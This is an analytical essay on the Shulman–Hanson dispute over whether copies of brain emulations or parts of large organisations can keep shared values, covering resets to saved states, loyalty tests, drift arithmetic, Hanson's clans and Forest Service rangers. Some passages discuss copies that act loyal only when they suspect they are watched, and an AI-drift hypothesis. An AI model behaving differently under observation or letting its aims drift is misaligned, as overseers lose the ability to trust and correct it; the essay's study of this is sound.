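# Shared values in large distributed minds: whether they can be separated from the parts, and whether the parts drift

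## The dispute between Shulman, Hanson and their commenters

Large organisations have many parts that do different work in different places, and some future minds may have the same structure. Each part learns things the others have no use for. The question is whether the parts can keep the same aims as they learn. An organisation that could write down its aims, give every part an identical copy and keep the copies fixed might grow to any size and still act as one. Aims that depend on local habits and opinions will tend to shift with them, so the parts of a large organisation may end up working toward different ends.

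Armies, churches and companies have faced this problem for centuries, but it took an unusually sharp form in a short exchange about software minds. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that groups of identical software copies would share aims so reliably that they would crowd out everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubted that large minds can share values so easily. Readers of the discussion forum LessWrong then argued over Hanson's answer.

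Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists posts by Shulman on Hanson's blog from 2006 onward, and Shulman became a co-blogger there in 2012. But Hanson had been writing about the economics of software minds without mentioning Shulman's paper, and a LessWrong post, *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, complained about the omission. That may be why Hanson's reply begins a little stiffly.

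### The terms

A *value* is something that a mind or organisation aims at for its own sake. A *belief* is something it takes to be true, and a *skill* is something it can do. For example, a relief agency may want fewer people to die of cholera, which is a value. It thinks a certain well carries the bacterium, which is a belief, and its field staff know how to test water, which is a skill. The agency also wants to dig new wells, but only because it believes clean wells save lives. Digging is therefore a means, not a value, because the agency would give it up if it gave up that belief.

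A *large mind* is a system of many thinking parts that people describe as one agent, such as a group of copies, an organisation or a computer the size of a planet. Its *subsystems* are the parts that take in their own information and adapt to their own tasks, like the agency's northern and southern branches.

*Value drift* is a change in a system's aims that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Suppose head office judges the northern branch by the number of wells it digs. After some years the staff's values may drift, so that they want wells for their own sake and keep digging them in places where nobody falls ill. If the branch learned that vaccines save more lives than wells and switched to vaccines, that would not be drift, because its founders would have approved.

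Values are *separable* if someone can store them, read them and keep them fixed while skills and beliefs change. Most of the dispute depends on the word "separable", which covers more than one idea.

A *brain emulation* is software that simulates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. The LessWrong reference page *whole brain emulation* lists the advantages such a mind might have over a biological one: it could run faster, copy itself, and keep backups while it experimented with changes to itself. Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates suggested emulations might be feasible by the middle of this century.

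A *superorganism* is a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Biologists apply the word to colonies of social insects, and Haidt (2011), in *Contingent Superorganism*, applies it to people as well. He writes that humans can serve a group as fully as ants do and, unlike ants, regardless of kinship, but only temporarily and under special conditions, above all conflict with another group.

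### Shulman's argument

Shulman argues that competition among emulations would favour superorganisms. Many of the gains he describes come from copying and deleting emulations without their objecting. An employer could call up a copy of a worker in peak condition, give it one short task and delete it. Trainers could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the others. Members of a superorganism would accept this treatment, while emulations that cared about their own survival would resist it.

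Other gains come from cooperating where laws can't enforce it. A firm that had developed a better worker would lose its profit if copies of that worker multiplied freely and drove wages down. Patents might not prevent this, but copies that shared the firm's aims would voluntarily limit their numbers. Shulman also imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for a population of self-concerned individuals. A superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new hardware, so its threat to start such a war would be much more credible.

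His reasoning runs in these steps:

1. Copies made from one saved emulation start with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions.
2. Psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software can reveal what those motives are.
3. Copies that work only for a limited time, and then make way for fresh copies of the same saved state, have no time to diverge. (Such a replacement is a *reset*.)
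4. A superorganism can therefore have any number of members with identical and stable motives.
5. Such members can produce more than self-concerned emulations, and can cooperate where no law binds them.
6. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computing power.
7. Superorganisms will therefore come to make up most of the population, unless some worldwide authority controls the competition.

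Shulman grants that copies would ordinarily change their values as their experiences differed, citing an earlier debate on this problem in which Hanson took part. His scheme keeps values stable by deleting copies on a schedule. It copies the whole person, including values, memories, skills and moods, and he does not describe values as something that could be extracted from a mind separately.

Sharing a value does not guarantee cooperation either, because members need to want the same outcome, and they can hold a value in identical words without doing so. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that if every emulation holds that the individual is paramount, their agreement gives the group no advantage. Similarly, copies that all think "I want to survive" have different goals, because "I" refers to a different copy each time. Shulman has an answer for copies with a common ancestor. If an emulation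 A creates B and C, and cares about them equally, then A has reason to make B and C care equally about each other.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson finds two arguments in the paper. The general one is that evolution should produce larger and larger groups with common values, because coordination brings huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and sharing values has few drawbacks. The other is specific to emulations, which are unusually easy to copy and test.

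The general argument works only if sharing values takes few resources. Hanson guesses that Shulman may think it does because he pictures a mind's values as a "relatively small static file". Working out which actions serve those values might take enormous effort, but storing the file would take almost none, and giving every part the same file would take no more resources than giving each part a different one. The image is Hanson's, but it has remained part of the dispute because it describes what would have to be true of large minds in general for sharing values to take almost no resources.

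Against it he sets these objections:

1. Many things besides values affect coordination. Parts whose values match perfectly may still coordinate badly, so it is unclear how much sharing a given amount of coordination requires.
2. It is far from obvious that anyone can easily separate the values of a large mind from its other contents.
3. Parts that evolve independently, as they adapt to different local circumstances, may also change their values independently.
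4. Finding and removing the resulting differences may be expensive.
5. Property rights, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains that Shulman describes, and cheaply.
6. The benefits of more value sharing may therefore fall short of its costs. Even where they exceed the costs, groups with shared values should become somewhat larger than they are now, which is a long way from one group that covers the world.

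Hanson hedges his objections about separation, independent change and expense with "may" or "far from obvious". He argues that Shulman has given no reason to think values are separable, and that a forecast of so great a change needs one. He does not claim to have shown that they are inseparable.

The evidence he does offer is a pattern across biology and history. Successful systems enforce a good deal of loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are more consistent within one animal's brain than within its species, and within a firm than within a nation. This fits the idea that values become harder to share as a system grows, and Haidt's picture of human loyalty as strong under threat but temporary. The pattern bears less directly on emulations, because Shulman's case depends on being able to copy a person, inspect the copy's brain and restore last week's version, which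 neither evolution nor human rulers could do.

Hanson responds separately to the argument about emulations. He argues that a system that allows only short-lived copies of one central mind would lose innovation because no copy would keep what it had learned on the job. He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds for loyal teams, so breeding for even more loyalty would probably weaken other abilities, such as mental agility. He concedes that one intensely trained emulation might supply all the workers for some range of tasks, and that those copies would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but he sees no reason for the effect to extend much further.

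Hanson proposes contracts instead. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer support itself. He notes that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and that they did not have to love a superorganism to live on those terms. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by copies of other people. Extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

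Contracts also have costs. In a separate LessWrong exchange, *What is the relevance of profit per employee to the question of the power of organizations?*, one participant asked why software minds would put up with agents whose values differed from their own. The commenter wrote that much of the present economy suffers from *principal-agent problems*, the losses that arise when someone who acts for another has different aims or information, and that much labour goes into guarding things. Trustworthy copies would save a good part of that expense. The reply, which did not dispute the saving, was that a monopolies commission might keep the agents separate to preserve diversity.

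Nobody in these exchanges estimated either cost. Contracts work well where a court can enforce them, as in Hanson's examples, but Shulman relies on cases where courts are weak or absent, such as piracy, treaties and war.

### The replies on LessWrong

The LessWrong discussion of Hanson's post began on 5 October 2011, and much of it concerned the word "independently". One commenter thought the parts of future large systems were unlikely to evolve independently, because light travels fast, information is easy to send, and the parts would be built to communicate and pool their knowledge. The commenter's example was a civilisation spreading through space. The settled regions would do the research and beam energy and results to the settlers at the frontier, who would report back what they found.

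Hanson clarified in the thread that he had used "independently" to mean "not completely interdependent", so that nobody could perfectly predict one part from the others. The parts could still influence one another. This condition can be called *partial independence*.

One reply was that perfect prediction is a rather demanding test. A person cannot perfectly predict the behaviour of one of their own cells, even though it has the same heritable material as its neighbours, because they cannot measure its starting state, do not know all the laws of physics and could not finish the computation. Another reply was that a large organisation can permit some value drift. A galactic federation might put up with rebels who were too few or too weak to threaten it. Divergence that is too small or too weak to change what the whole does is *tolerated dissent*. Serious disharmony would be larger, such as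 a quarrel over which side of the galaxy should launch a mission to another galaxy.

Another commenter singled out Hanson's doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. The commenter wrote that this point seemed correct and deserved more emphasis, and that, if true, it would be enough to undermine the Shulman argument Hanson was discussing.

A commenter objected that other kinds of machine intelligence would arrive before emulations and do most of civilisation's thinking. Shulman agreed that emulations would probably not come first. He said the paper was about what would follow if they did, and that some of its points also applied to other kinds of mind.

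The objection to perfect prediction is right. Partial independence cannot show that values diverge, because nearly every system with more than one part has it. Parts that adapt to different work are likely to behave unpredictably, whatever they value. Two doctors who both want only to cure their patients will often surprise each other, because their patients differ. But the objection does not show that minds can keep their values in a separate file. Hanson needed only the possibility that values shift along with everything else, and the remark about cells gives no reason to exclude it for minds. Cells inherit their shared material in a molecule that stays largely the same while the cell specialises, and the dispute is about whether minds contain anything like that.

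### Stored apart, readable apart, changeable apart

Hanson doubts that values "can easily be separated from other large mind parts". This could mean several things, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

Values are *stored apart* if they are in a definite place. They are *readable apart* if someone can find out what they are without understanding everything else about the mind. They are *changeable apart* if someone can change them without changing skills and beliefs, or vice versa.

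Values might be stored separately from the rest of a mind, readable, or changeable on their own, and any of these might be true without the others. An encrypted charter is stored separately, but nobody can read it. An old friend's values may be easy to read after thirty years of watching the trade-offs she makes, although nobody could point to where they are in her brain. A drug might make a person more patient without affecting their French, even if the chemist who made it doesn't know where either is stored.

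How the aim is stored matters least. Suppose the relief agency does keep its aim, "prevent deaths from cholera", in a file. Each branch still has to decide whether that includes a patient who had cholera but died of a heart condition, and whether a death expected in ten years matters as much as one expected next week. The branches decide using concepts formed by their own experience, so two branches with identical files can come to pursue different things. A static file would do what the general argument requires only if the parts' interpretation of it also stayed fixed, but that interpretation is part of the beliefs and skills that local work changes.

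The commenter's point about inseparability counts heavily against the general argument, in which every part of a growing mind adapts freely and keeps the same values without extra effort, because that requires values that stay the same while everything around them changes. It doesn't defeat the scheme Shulman describes for emulations, since copying a whole mind copies its values wherever in the mind they are. Testers must be able to read those values well enough to choose a trustworthy original, but no one has to store or change them separately from the rest of the mind. However, because the reset restores everything, it also erases what the copy has learned.

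### Shared facts and shared values

The reply that information is cheap runs into a different difficulty. Pooling knowledge makes beliefs agree. It does not by itself make values agree.

In a common model of choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes *s*, of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*). P is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if it takes the action, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Perfect communication can bring every part of a large mind to the same P, but it doesn't change any part's U.

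Suppose both branches of the relief agency have seen the same reports. They agree that one plan would prevent 100 deaths and produce 10 wells, and that another would prevent 60 deaths and produce 50 wells. The southern branch still wants to save lives, so it chooses the first plan. The northern branch has come to want wells, so it chooses the second. They choose differently even though they no longer disagree about any fact. Better information may even have widened the split, because when both were unsure what the plans would achieve, they might have chosen the same one by luck.

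The commenter's reply still has some force. Many apparent conflicts of values are really conflicts about means. If the northern branch wants wells only because it believes that they save lives, it will change its mind when it sees good figures on vaccines. Communication also makes drift easier to notice. A head office that sees every plan and every result can spot the branch that keeps choosing wells over lives, which reduces the effort of detection that worried Hanson. Parts can also send one another orders, criticism, praise, training and new staff, any of which may change what the receiver wants. *Synchronisation*, the exchange by which separated parts return to a common state, can therefore cover beliefs alone or values as well.

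Some historical evidence supports the commenter. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the speed of communication, describes how cultures broke into subcultures, and dialects became separate languages, as groups spread over wide areas. Horses, books and the printing press then brought people into closer contact. Distance and slow messages seem to let groups grow apart in more than their factual beliefs. But a language is a convention, and people who share one can want opposite things. Although this history shows that isolation encourages divergence, it is much weaker evidence that contact ends it.

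### Entangled values can move together

Hanson's doubts about separation and about independent change are different claims, though they appear together in his post and are easy to confuse. A mind's values can depend on everything else it has learned and still stay the same across all its parts, as long as the parts learn the same things. If a thousand copies of one person lived through identical days, an experience that made one of them more cautious would make them all more cautious by the same amount. Their values would never differ, even though nobody could extract those values as a file.

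For small changes, a rough formula captures the relation:

gap in values ≈ *s* × *d*

Here *d* is how far apart two subsystems have grown in what they have learned, and *s* is how strongly a mind's values respond to what it learns. If values can be changed completely independently of beliefs and skills, *s* is zero, and the parts can specialise to any degree without their values diverging. If the parts learn the same things, *d* is zero, and it makes no difference how entangled their values are. Values diverge only when both numbers are above zero, so Hanson's worry requires both entanglement and separate learning, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

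The participants proposed changing different factors. The static file would hold *s* near zero. Easy communication and Shulman's reset would both reduce *d*, the reset by cutting off separate learning before it has gone far. The LessWrong replies overlooked a limit on what communication can do. A large mind divides up its work so that its parts can become good at different things. A branch that tests water all day will acquire habits and a sense of what matters that its reports to the centre don't convey, and a system that reduced *d* to zero would have given up specialising.

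The formula compares the parts only with one another, so agreement among them doesn't prove that their values have held. The thousand copies who grow cautious together still agree perfectly, but they may all have drifted from what the original person would have endorsed. To detect such drift, a large mind needs a record of where it started, such as a saved state.

Separable values can also drift. A branch that keeps its aims in a legible file may rewrite that file. The separation that makes values easy to protect also makes them easy to replace.

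### How many rebels a federation can bear

Hanson's objection about cost is weaker if a federation can tolerate a few rebels. If most divergence does no harm, the federation only has to find and remove the dissent that could change what the whole does. Many organisations survive with a fair number of employees who have stopped believing in the mission.

Whether it works in general depends on whether the rebels' share of the population grows. In Shulman's own account of competition, the superorganism profits because its members refrain from copying themselves too much. Suppose that one member in a million stops refraining, and that its line doubles every month relative to the others. Twenty doublings multiply it about a million times, so in less than two years the rebels would match the loyal members in number. Dissent that doesn't affect how fast members copy themselves can stay rare indefinitely,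 but a dissenting part that wants more copies of itself is dangerous at almost any starting size unless someone notices it early. That is harder when the parts are far apart, a difficulty that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) raises for law enforcement in space.

Dissent can also add up across branches while staying too small in any one of them to look like rebellion. If the same kind of work makes a thousand branches each drift a little in the same direction, the whole will drift with them. Small drifts in different directions will largely cancel out.

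Shulman and Hanson argued about large minds in general, and at that level neither could show that the other was wrong. An actual system, whether made of people, cells or software, gives firmer answers to four questions:

1. **How separable are its values?** A system may store its values apart, or let others read them apart, or let others change them apart, and having one of these properties does not imply the rest.
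2. **How far do its parts adapt alone?** This covers what each part learns that the others do not, and how long it goes on learning before anything brings it back.
3. **What do the parts exchange?** Reports and data can align beliefs. Aligning values takes something more, such as correction, common training or the replacement of the part itself.
4. **How much dissent can the whole survive?** The answer depends on the number and strength of the dissenters, on whether they pull in one direction, and on whether their dissent helps them to multiply.

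## Brain emulations reset to a saved state

Finding a person's values inside an emulation would be difficult, and Hanson explained why to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. People who write a program directly can specify its goals, but emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. Shulman's design avoids the need to find the values by copying the whole emulation and replacing each copy before experience has changed it much. Each replacement discards what the copy has learned, and much of the argument about the design concerns how much learning would be lost.

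### How the design works

Operators begin by choosing a state to save. People's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman suggests saving each emulation regularly and looking for the moment when it was most productive. Storage should not be an obstacle. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own experienced time.

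Testers then stage situations to check the loyalty of copies made from that state. To find out whether an emulation would take a bribe, they can offer bribes to a hundred copies in a hundred different ways, and no copy will remember the other offers. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described testing and retesting one person by restarting them from the beginning each time. An ordinary employer can't do this, because someone who has seen through one fake bribe will be on guard for the next.

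Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. He thinks that those in unusual situations will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. That may suit the employer, since a real bribe would also look like a test. But it makes the results hard to interpret, because a copy that refuses every bribe may be honest or may only assume that someone is watching. Inspecting the software might show which, although Hanson thinks emulations could read only the surface of one another's minds.

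Once a state has passed, operators make as many copies as there is work for, run each one briefly, then delete it and give its hardware to a fresh copy. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and has nothing to carry over to the next day. The surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and every copy starts out having just woken from it. Each copy operates until it begins to tire, finishes its current operation, and gives way to a fresh copy. Shulman guesses that this scheduling might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

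Some jobs require more learning than a copy can do before it passes its peak. For these, a copy first learns what the job requires, operators save it as a new snapshot, and copies of that snapshot do short pieces of the work. Shulman covers this step in one sentence, in his discussion of productivity. In his discussion of loyalty, he describes copies that always return to the *same* saved state, and he doesn't explain how operators should test a new one.

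In some jobs the forgetting is useful. Shulman imagines two distrustful countries that inspect each other for banned technology, using joint teams of copies. If the inspectors regularly return to a saved state, neither country has to fear that they will use what they saw to plan an attack. A government could also staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved state, perhaps enough of them to assign one to every other resident. Resetting preserves the copies' values, whether good or bad. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal democratic constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

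### Why copies might consent

The design works much better if copies accept deletion. One of Shulman's reasons for expecting them to consent comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity is not what matters in survival.

In the lecture notes *Personal identity and division*, Speaks (2018) explains Parfit's argument through an imaginary operation. Surgeons move each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, and nothing makes her one rather than the other, so Parfit concludes that strictly speaking she has not survived. Yet she would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and a second success would hardly make the outcome bad. If each transplant has a 60 per cent chance of success, a patient who cared only about identity should ask for one transplant rather than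 two, because the chance that exactly one of two succeeds is just 48 per cent, but Speaks thinks almost anybody would ask for both. On Parfit's view, what matters is *psychological continuity*, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links a person at one time to a person at another, whatever causes it.

The closest real case to a reset is a sleeping pill Parfit had taken, which erased his memory of the half-hour before he slept. Someone who solves a problem during that half-hour has to leave a letter for the person who will wake up in the morning. Parfit thought the loss was small. Hanson told Cerullo in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book* that a guest who takes a drug that will make them forget a party doesn't expect to die when the party ends. Shulman agrees, and his paper cites a 1994 article by Hanson and compares deletion to waking with no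 memory of a night of carousing. In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky applies much the same view to digital people.

Shulman also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He points out that the question was about a person's future self, not about copies that exist at the same time. This limits the comfort the survey offers, because a copy near the end of its shift leaves behind only other copies, and none of them will remember the shift.

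Other people might accept deletion because they care about something more than their own survival. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they do, might agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more good.

The soldier accepts deletion because of a value, while a follower of Parfit may accept it because of a belief about survival and be thoroughly selfish in other respects. Copies that accept deletion therefore do not necessarily share the organisation's aims, and an employer who wants copies that do has to test for the two traits separately.

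Consent also becomes harder to rely on as runs get longer. A copy that has worked for 200 hours may have learned a trade and made friends. The saved state contains none of that, and the copy agreed to the arrangement before it had any of it to lose. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* found Hanson too confident about this, because each copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, and ending it looked like a huge potential source of conflict. Hanson answers that people can learn to see endings in many ways, and that competition will select the attitudes that make emulations productive. This might explain why willing copies would be common, but it doesn't settle whether deletion wrongs them. Salamon allowed that moral objections might prevent the whole approach.

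### An illustrative sum: learning against drift

Nobody has measured how fast an emulation's values would change, so the figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose an emulated auditor needs 20 hours to learn a company's accounts before she can do any useful work. In each hour that she runs, there is a chance of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, that her values drift, so that she begins to care more about pleasing the company than about honest accounts. The chance that she has drifted after *T* hours is then

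1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*T*

If operators reset the emulation after 40 hours, she spends half her time learning, and the chance that she drifts is about 2 per cent. If they wait 200 hours, she spends only a tenth of her time learning, but the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent.

Resetting limits how long a drifted copy goes on working, though it doesn't make drift less likely in any given hour. On average, a copy spends roughly 1 per cent of a 40-hour run drifted, and 5 per cent of a 200-hour run. The better schedule therefore depends on how much damage a drifted copy does. If each hour of a drifted auditor's work does damage equal to the value of two loyal hours, the best run length is about 200 hours. If the damage equals fifty loyal hours, it is about 40. The best length is roughly the square root of 2*L*/*kh*, where *L* is the learning time, *h* the hourly chance of drift and *k* the damage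 per drifted hour, measured in loyal hours. An employer would reset the guards of a weapons store far more often than its auditors, because a drifted guard could do more damage.

Suppose one copy spends 20 hours learning the accounts, operators save it, and 1,000 copies start work from that snapshot. The employer pays for those 20 hours once instead of 1,000 times.

| Schedule for 1,000 auditors | Share of time spent learning | Chance that a given auditor has drifted by the end | Part of that chance common to all 1,000 |
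|---|---|---|---|
| Start untrained, reset after 40 hours | 50% | 2.0% | none |
| Start untrained, reset after 200 hours | 10% | 9.5% | none |
| Start from the trained snapshot, run for 20 hours | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Start from the trained snapshot, run for 1 hour | 2% | 1.0% | nearly all |

Compared with the 40-hour reset, running copies of the snapshot for 20 hours nearly doubles the useful work per hour. The chance that any one auditor drifts stays at 2 per cent, because she still has 40 hours of experience. But the auditors can now all drift together. Under the old schedule, about 20 of the 1,000 auditors would drift separately, and their colleagues might catch them. Under the new schedule, there is a 1 per cent chance that the trained auditor had already drifted when operators saved her, in which case all 1,000 copies want to please the company. Comparing the copies would not reveal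 the drift, since they would agree.

The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on testing the snapshot. Since one test covers 1,000 workers, operators can justify a very thorough one. If it catches nine drifted snapshots out of ten, the chance that an accepted snapshot has drifted falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But a trained copy is harder to test than a fresh one. Testers can compare her with the saved original, yet she should behave differently because she now knows the accounts. They have to work out whether a change in her behaviour comes from what she knows or from what she wants. Simple resetting avoids this problem, which arises with the first new snapshot.

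A long career would need many snapshots. After 50 rounds of 20 hours each, the chance that the latest version has drifted is about 39 per cent without tests. With the test it is about 5 per cent, if the test misses the same tenth of drifts every time. Both figures rise with each further round, and an institution meant to last forever would keep adding rounds. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has proposed a similar "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" for AI systems, under which a system with the right aims will generally lose them after enough successive modifications, even if the modifications have to do well on fixed but unreliable measures of those aims.

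Market competition makes the problem worse. Shulman warns that where it is intense, lineages may have to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. Operators who doubted a snapshot would then have to weigh their doubts against the risk of falling behind competitors.

Parfit's letter suggests that a copy could preserve what it learns more easily by writing it down for its successor. Notes convey facts better than they convey a feel for the work. They should also pass on fewer changes in values, although an auditor whose values had drifted could still write a persuasive letter. As the notes accumulate, however, each fresh copy needs longer to read them, and the 20 hours of learning time gradually return.

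### What snapshots leave of Hanson's objections

New snapshots partly address the worry in *Shulman On Superorgs* about lost innovation. They work when someone knows in advance that the learning is worth saving, as with the auditor's 20 hours. They help less with accidental discoveries. If one copy in 1,000 notices a better way to check an invoice, the idea is lost when she is reset, unless she has written it down or operators have saved her state first.

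Hanson's later book weakens the objection. He expects an emulation economy to grow mainly by adding hardware and workers, so innovation would matter less than it does today, though still a great deal. A lineage that innovated slowly but worked cheaply might do well.

Hanson's point about merging is harder to answer. Suppose one copy spends five years auditing banks while another audits shipping companies. Hanson doubts that there would be an easy way to combine them into one mind with both sets of skills. Operators can save both auditors, but this does not give them one who can do both jobs. They could train a single copy in one trade and then the other, but this takes twice as long and gives her values twice as long to change. Researchers can at least try merging copies of AI models that were trained separately, but *The Age of Em* treats merging minds only as a variation on its main scenario.

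Hanson also argued that the emulation with the best average performance may be worse at every task than the specialist in that task. For example, one emulation might score 8 out of 10 at both auditing and negotiating, while a second scores 10 at auditing and 3 at negotiating, and a third scores the reverse. The generalist has the best average, but an employer who hires both specialists gets a 10 in each job. An organisation can get some of this benefit by training copies of one person for different jobs and keeping a snapshot of each, although this won't produce every talent found in different people.

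With separate snapshots, the bank auditor and the shipping auditor have different histories, and their values may have diverged along with their skills. Resetting each to her own snapshot stops any gap from growing but doesn't close it. Twenty jobs also require testing twenty snapshots. Separate snapshots make specialists possible, but they give up the single common version that Shulman's account of loyalty relied on.

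Resets don't address the objection that extra loyalty would reduce mental agility. Shulman partly answers it. He thinks some people already have the necessary combinations of values and beliefs, so operators could look for them instead of reshaping everyone else. But the most productive person in the world may not be among them, so operators might still have to give up some productivity.

Hanson's contracts also remain a strong alternative. The auditor could agree in advance that each copy will work for 20 hours and then end, in return for a payment to the surviving version of her. Hanson concedes that such deals would favour people who accept them peacefully, but he thinks this would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism. The employer would get most of the savings from short runs without any shared aims, but not an auditor who stays honest when nobody can check her work.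 A contract can more easily set when a copy ends than what it wants, so Shulman's loyalty tests are most useful in jobs where the copy's motives matter.

### Clans in *The Age of Em*

By 2016 short-lived copies were central to Hanson's own forecast. These copies, which he calls *spurs*, split off at the start of a working day, and by the end of it they stop running or retire to a much slower speed. Spurs cost a half or a third as much as other workers but give up the chance to learn from their work. In the book's *Introduction*, most of the emulations running at any moment are spurs, and an emulation about to end a spur asks "Do I want to remember this?" instead of wondering whether to die. If an emulation becomes depressed or lovesick, others may also treat it by restoring a version from before the trouble began.

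The spurs belong to *clans*, each made up of all the copies descended from one original human. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to do most of the work. He predicts that members will trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Each clan raises money, bargains with employers and takes part in politics as a unit. Clans are also legally liable for what their members do, so they regulate members' behaviour to protect the clan's reputation.

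In Hanson's account, clans try to prevent their members from competing or arguing with one another, and members bond better if they avoid meeting directly. These precautions would make little sense if copies of one person agreed about everything, so Hanson doesn't assume that common descent is enough to keep a clan together.

Work makes the members of a clan less alike. Employers usually copy whole teams at once, and teammates then socialise and retire together. Hanson thinks new teams will quickly develop their own cultures. In an earlier chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he likewise expected emulations to identify more with a particular team than with their individual personality. A clan may offer each member advice based on the lives of similar copies, but the advice is less useful when the member's team has its own culture. Emulations that run at different speeds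 also grow apart, and Hanson lists the fragmentation of clans among his alternative scenarios.

Contact between the copies might slow this drift, if they want it. In Overcoming Bias' *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asks readers to picture a hundred copies of their own community, each with slightly different customers or local constraints, and to consider whether they would want to learn from the other groups or have nothing to do with them. A group that avoids the others protects its sense of being unique, but loses the chance to notice how far it has drifted.

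All of this is forecasting, because nobody has an emulation to observe. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 per cent whether or not they did. He often assumes that competition will lead people to the best institutions, which the blogger behind Slate Star Codex thought was dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), granted the technology but still did not find Hanson's reasoning rigorous.

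But Hanson also expects nepotism within clans to cause more trouble than family nepotism does now, and to make expert advice less reliable. An auditor who would never betray her clan might overlook a false entry made by another copy of herself. A firm that employs several clans would want her to put honest accounts ahead of her clan, and sharing all her values with the other copies doesn't guarantee that she will.

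## Rangers of the US Forest Service

Employers can't return a human worker to last month's state. People who work far from head office remember what they learn there, make friends, and may come to want what their neighbours want. Hanson's evidence that large groups share values poorly comes from organisations of such people, but *Shulman On Superorgs* presents it as a general pattern, without figures. The United States Forest Service allows a closer look, because researchers have studied its staff's loyalties since the 1950s.

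The Forest Service took charge of the national forests in 1905, and by 1997 they covered 191 million acres. Each forest is divided into districts, each run by a *district ranger*. Above the rangers are forest supervisors, regional foresters and the Chief in Washington. People in this chain of command are *line officers*, and all other employees are *staff*.

In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman asked why such a dispersed organisation had not fragmented. He studied five rangers in different parts of the country, looking first for whatever might lead them to act independently and then for whatever stopped them. In *Let's Look Again* (2017), he explained that he had wanted to describe how the agency's policies became action in the field, not to judge the policies. His study is better evidence of how the agency controlled its rangers than of how often they obeyed,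 which a sample of five out of several hundred can't show.

### What pulled the rangers apart

Rangers fought fires, managed commercial use of the forest, provided recreation and protected the land, mostly out of sight of their superiors. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a podcast's summary of Kaufman's book, lists the pressures he thought could have split the agency. Communication within the agency was difficult. Firms that wanted timber or other resources were in constant contact with the ranger, while head office was far away. A ranger might "go native" and put the local community's wishes above the Service's.

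Rangers also had opinions of their own. Kaufman wrote that people do not shed their values and preferences when they join an organisation, and that experience outside work keeps reinforcing them. He thought this mattered most in the field, where leaders had few chances to change anyone's outlook in person. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, note that, according to Kaufman, rangers had effectively thwarted three national policies: control over private forestry, the deliberate use of fire to manage land, and the purchase of new land. This was partly because the policies conflicted with the rangers' personal values.

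So even the agency that became the textbook case of unity had some dissent strong enough to stop particular policies. But the dissent did not vary by district. If rangers across the country resisted the same three policies, they probably did so because of something they shared, such as their training, rather than because each had adapted to a different place.

### How the agency held them together

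Kaufman found that the Forest Service controlled its rangers in several ways. It made many decisions for them in advance, through a detailed manual and numerous further directives. Rangers had to report on their work and keep diaries of how they spent their time, and inspectors visited to compare their work with what the manual required. Rangers who departed from the manual could expect to be corrected.

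The agency also moved its rangers often, officially to give them wide experience and prepare them for promotion. But a ranger who expected to leave in a few years had less reason to side with the local ranchers. Apple (1997), in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*, a review of the agency's history, writes that Kaufman also noticed that the moves made the Forest Service the one constant in a ranger's life.

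A transfer acts as a partial reset. It cuts short the ranger's attachment to one place before that attachment grows strong, but the ranger keeps the skills learned there. The drawback is that the district loses someone who knew its roads, weather and people.

Selection and training shaped the rangers more deeply. The first Chief, Gifford Pinchot, recruited selectively and expected his foresters to follow a strict code of conduct. Later recruits came overwhelmingly from a single profession, rose through the same ranks and learned the same language and symbols. By the time they ran a district, rangers had largely adopted the agency's aims as their own. The rangers Kaufman studied felt they exercised a great deal of discretion, yet their superiors generally approved of their choices.

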